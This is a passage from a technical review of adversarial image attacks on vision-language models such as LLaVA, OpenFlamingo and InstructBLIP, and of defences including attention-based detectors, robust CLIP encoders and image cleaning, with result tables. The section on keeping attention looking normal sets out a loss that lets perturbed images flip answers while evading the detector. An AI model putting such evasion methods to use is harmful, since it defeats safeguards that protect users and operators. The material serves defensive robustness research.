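| PGD on the answer, 8/255 | ImageNet | 93.8% | 10.0% |
| PGD on the image encoder, 8/255 | ImageNet | 100% | 10.0% |
| Attack-Bard, made on other models | NIPS2017 | 100% | 5.5% |

The detector handles unfamiliar attacks well but misses many of the least visible ones. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it misses about one attacked image in six. The Vision-language model Manipulation Attack turned almost every "yes" into "no" at the same budget, though it was tested on other models.

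Zhang and colleagues also report a 10% false alarm rate for one COCO test. They attribute it to the difference between the training and test attacks, but changing the attack can't change how often the detector flags clean images. The figures for that test are identical to those for ImageNet, so they are probably a copying error. False alarms seem to increase because the photographs are different, which would matter in practice. If one image in 100 is an attack and the detector flags 10% of clean images, only about 9% of its alarms are real. Requiring an alarm on three different probe questions reduced false alarms on ImageNet to 5.7%, while still catching 90.3% of the images attacked through the answer.

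The method needs one extra run of the model per image, and each model needs its own classifier. It also worked on three models that use FlanT5, a language model with a separate encoder and decoder. For these models, the detector used the decoder's cross-attention to the image tokens and caught 91.7% to 96.9% of attacked images.

### An attack that keeps attention looking normal

An attacker who knows about this detector can add it to the loss. Let $A_p(x)$ be the attention map for the probe question, and suppose the classifier flags an image when $w\cdot A_p(x)+b$ is positive. To turn "yes" into "no" without an alarm, the attacker could minimise

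$$m(x+\delta)+\mu\,\max\big(0,\;w\cdot A_p(x+\delta)+b+\kappa\big)$$

where $m$ is the answer margin, $\mu$ sets the weight of the second term and $\kappa$ is a safety gap. An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's parameters could instead penalise the distance between $A_p(x+\delta)$ and $A_p(x)$, because they have the original image. If the defender keeps the probe question secret, the attacker could average the penalty over many yes/no questions. Each additional question requires another run of the model at every step.

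An attack can change the answer without changing attention. In the earlier two-patch example, setting the dog patch's value to zero was enough. This is harder in a real model because a token's key and value come from the same features, and changing a value in one layer affects the queries and keys of later layers. The penalty would therefore probably make the attack less successful, but *PIP* doesn't show by how much, because it tests no attacks designed to avoid detection.

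The tests of the PGD-trained classifier also don't include an attack that deliberately moves attention. Attention Hijacking, which makes the response attend to the image more than to the question, might be easier to detect because it changes attention strongly and is designed to work for any question. But its attention pattern could differ from the one the classifier learned from PGD.

### Attention shifts in hallucinated answers

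Wen and colleagues look for wrong answers instead of altered images. Their 2026 method, CADMP, compares the attention over image tokens in each pair of neighbouring layers:

$$S_l=\sum_j a_{l,j}\,\big(\log a_{l,j}-\log a_{l-1,j}\big)$$

The symbol $a_{l,j}$ stands for the share of layer $l$'s image attention that goes to image token $j$. On Qwen2.5-VL, hallucinated objects had larger shifts than real ones, especially between layers 8 and 16. The method finds the largest shift and uses the attention map from just before it to grey out the 30% of the image that received the most attention. It then measures how much the probability of the same answer token falls. A small neural network combines the shifts and the probabilities into a score.

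On POPE, a score based on attention shifts ranked hallucinated answers above correct ones 81.1% to 82.5% of the time across three models, all with joint self-attention. A much simpler score, the uncertainty of the model's output, did so 80.8% to 83.2% of the time. The attention shifts therefore added little on yes/no questions, although they helped much more with captions.

None of the four test datasets contains adversarially altered images, and the masking step might fail on such images. If the perturbation that causes the false "no" lies in the most attended patches, greying out those patches would sharply lower the probability of "no". The method treats a sharp drop as a sign that the answer rests on real visual evidence, so it could mistake a successful attack for a reliable answer.

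### Training the image encoder to resist

Adversarial fine-tuning continues a network's training on attacked images. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, apply it to the CLIP image encoder that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo share. Their method, FARE, minimises

$$\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x_i)\|^2$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. For each training image $x_i$, ten steps of PGD look for the altered image $z$ whose features lie furthest from the original encoder's features for $x_i$. The training step then changes the new encoder's parameters to bring them closer. The new encoder also stays close to the old one on unaltered images, so it can replace it without any retraining of the language model.

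To test the result, the researchers used APGD to attack the model's answers to 500 VQAv2 questions, trying several correct answers as the starting point and then adding targeted attacks. The number after FARE is the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255.

| Model and encoder | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | POPE F1, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 84.5 |
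| LLaVA-1.5, FARE-2 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% | 80.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, FARE-4 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% | 76.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, original CLIP | 48.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE-4 | 46.1% | 23.6% | 21.0% | |

The improvement appears both in LLaVA, which uses joint self-attention, and in OpenFlamingo, which has cross-attention layers. It is only partial, since LLaVA with FARE-4 loses more than half its accuracy at 4/255. The VQAv2 scores combine all question types, so they don't show how many yes/no answers an attacker could still flip. The POPE scores come from unaltered images, so they show only how much the defence reduces performance when there is no attack.

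FARE-4 also blocked all 150 attempts to make LLaVA write a chosen sentence at 4/255, even with 10,000 steps per attempt, whereas all 150 succeeded with the original encoder. But making a model write a whole sentence is much harder than making it answer "no".

Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, and running the new encoder takes no extra computation. None of the attacks in *Robust CLIP* uses an attention loss. An encoder with more stable features should make both keys and values harder to change, so it may well resist attacks that do use one. However, Attention Hijacking's main tests allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the larger limit used in FARE training.

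### Stronger encoders and stronger tests

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) later dropped the requirement to stay close to the original CLIP and used larger robust encoders. It reports 52.12% accuracy on VQAv2 at 4/255, compared with 42.50% for FARE-4, but the lead shrank to less than two points at 8/255. Adding the original CLIP encoder alongside the robust one raised clean accuracy from 68.02% to 76.26%, but accuracy at 4/255 fell to 32.56%, presumably because the attacker could attack the model through the weaker encoder.

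The attack in these tests was too weak to establish how robust the models are. LLaVA with the original CLIP still scored 34.80% at a perturbation limit of 4/255, whereas the attack in *Robust CLIP* reduced its score to zero.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured how much robustness scores depend on the strength of the attack. They ran APGD once with a single correct answer, and then ran a stronger version that used several correct answers and repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the questions the model still answered correctly. The scores are averages over four VQA datasets.

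| Encoder and training of LLaVA | Clean | 8/255, single answer | 8/255, stronger attack | POPE F1, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 86.35 |
| FARE-4 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% | 77.06 |
| Robust encoder, ordinary training | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% | 83.42 |
| Robust encoder, adversarial training | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% | 84.80 |

The robust encoder in the last two rows was trained on attacked images paired with captions from the web, and is the same size as CLIP's. For the last row, Malik and colleagues also attacked the images while training the projection and the language model. Each attack used three PGD steps, which adds three forward and backward passes to every training step.

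Compared with FARE-4, this combination is more than twice as accurate under the stronger attack and loses much less on POPE, but it requires retraining the vision-language model. The encoder matters most, since the same adversarial training with the original CLIP encoder lowered clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under the stronger attack at zero.

Malik and colleagues also put the robust encoder into a version of OpenFlamingo with cross-attention, where it did better than CLIP and FARE-4 on every task. But they averaged clean and attacked scores, so it is unclear how much the encoder protects against attacks. Their attacks also target the model's answer rather than its attention.

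### Examining one part of the image at a time

*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an example in which a model couldn't name the objects in an attacked image but correctly identified a dog when asked only about the left side.

One method first asks the model to list the objects at the top, bottom, left and right of the image. The model then generates several candidates for each sentence of its answer. The method keeps the candidate with the highest weighted sum of its similarity to the object list and its CLIP similarity to the image.

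Gao and colleagues say the method does especially well on noisy images. On unaltered POPE images, it improved on a baseline that used only the similarity to the image, raising accuracy from 82.8% to 84.5% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 86.0% to 86.6% on Llama 3.2 Vision, which has cross-attention layers.

The method suits descriptions better than yes/no answers. If the list contains a dog, the sentence "No, there is no dog" may resemble it about as closely as "Yes, there is a dog", because both mention a dog. The method also asks its extra questions of the same model, using the same altered image. An attacker who knows the prompt can include it in the loss, and an attack such as Attention Hijacking might corrupt the list even if the attacker doesn't know the prompt.

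### Adding noise and processing the image

A defender can also alter the image before the model receives it. Malik and colleagues added random noise to attacked images and found that LLaVA with the original CLIP recovered to about the level of models with robust encoders. The average cosine similarity between features of attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The benefit persisted when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image, but they acknowledge that the benefit doesn't extend to attackers with full knowledge of the defence.

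Wang and colleagues tested whether Attention Hijacking survives ordinary processing. They used InternVL-2.5, a joint self-attention model, with a refusal as the target response. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Processing | Attention Hijacking, original question | Attention Hijacking, unrelated questions | PGD, original question | PGD, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.6% | 80.0% | 1.2% |
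| Gaussian noise | 89.4% | 70.0% | 71.8% | 1.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.8% | 62.0% | 71.8% | 1.0% |
| Rotation | 81.0% | 70.4% | 70.0% | 0.9% |
| Centre crop | 80.0% | 74.0% | 68.0% | 0.7% |

Attention Hijacking still succeeds more often than PGD in every case, but image processing weakens it more. On the original question, JPEG compression removes about a quarter of Attention Hijacking's successes but only a tenth of PGD's, reducing its lead from 20 percentage points to 4. Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 75.2% on unrelated questions, but this includes the unprocessed images. The average without them is 69.1%.

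The paper doesn't report how strong the noise or compression was, so heavier processing might stop more attacks. On the other hand, an attacker could optimise the images to survive processing, which the experiment didn't do. The experiment also didn't test detectors or robust encoders.

### Cleaning an image by its attention

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, use attention to decide how to alter the image. Several of them had also worked on *PIP*. The defender adds random noise $r$ to the received image $x'$ and records the attention from the first answer token to the image tokens. In a simple version of the method, the defender then changes the received image to bring its attention closer to that of the noisy copy:

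$$x_{\text{cleaned}}=x'-\beta\,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla_{x'}\,\|A(x')-A(x'+r)\|\Big)$$

The final version of F3 makes larger changes to pixels with larger gradients. On InstructBLIP, Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered the VQAv2 score from 75.95 to 24.88, and F3 raised it to 54.74. Random noise of the same maximum strength, 32/255, raised it only to 31.34.

It is less clear that the method works by restoring normal attention. The researchers also tested the simple version with the clean image's true attention map as the target, which a real defender wouldn't have. It scored 45.89, no better than the 46.15 with a noisy copy. The changes may help mainly by disrupting the attack's perturbation.

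The defence lowers the score on clean images from 75.95 to 63.26 and makes each answer take about four times as long. DiffPure, which cleans images with a separate image-generating model, scored 61.64 in a test where F3 scored 52.52, but took about 50 times as long as an undefended model.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 60.23 with F3, 43.08 with random resizing and padding, and 33.02 with JPEG compression. To save time, they cut the attack from 100 steps to 20 and averaged each gradient over 10 random versions instead of 20. The cleaning step contains a sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradients through it carry little information. In describing the attack, the researchers mention no way around this, and a better attack might do considerably more damage.

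All the attacks on F3 target the answer. An attacker could also add a loss on the model's attention to noisy copies of the image, so that the defender's reference attention is already wrong.
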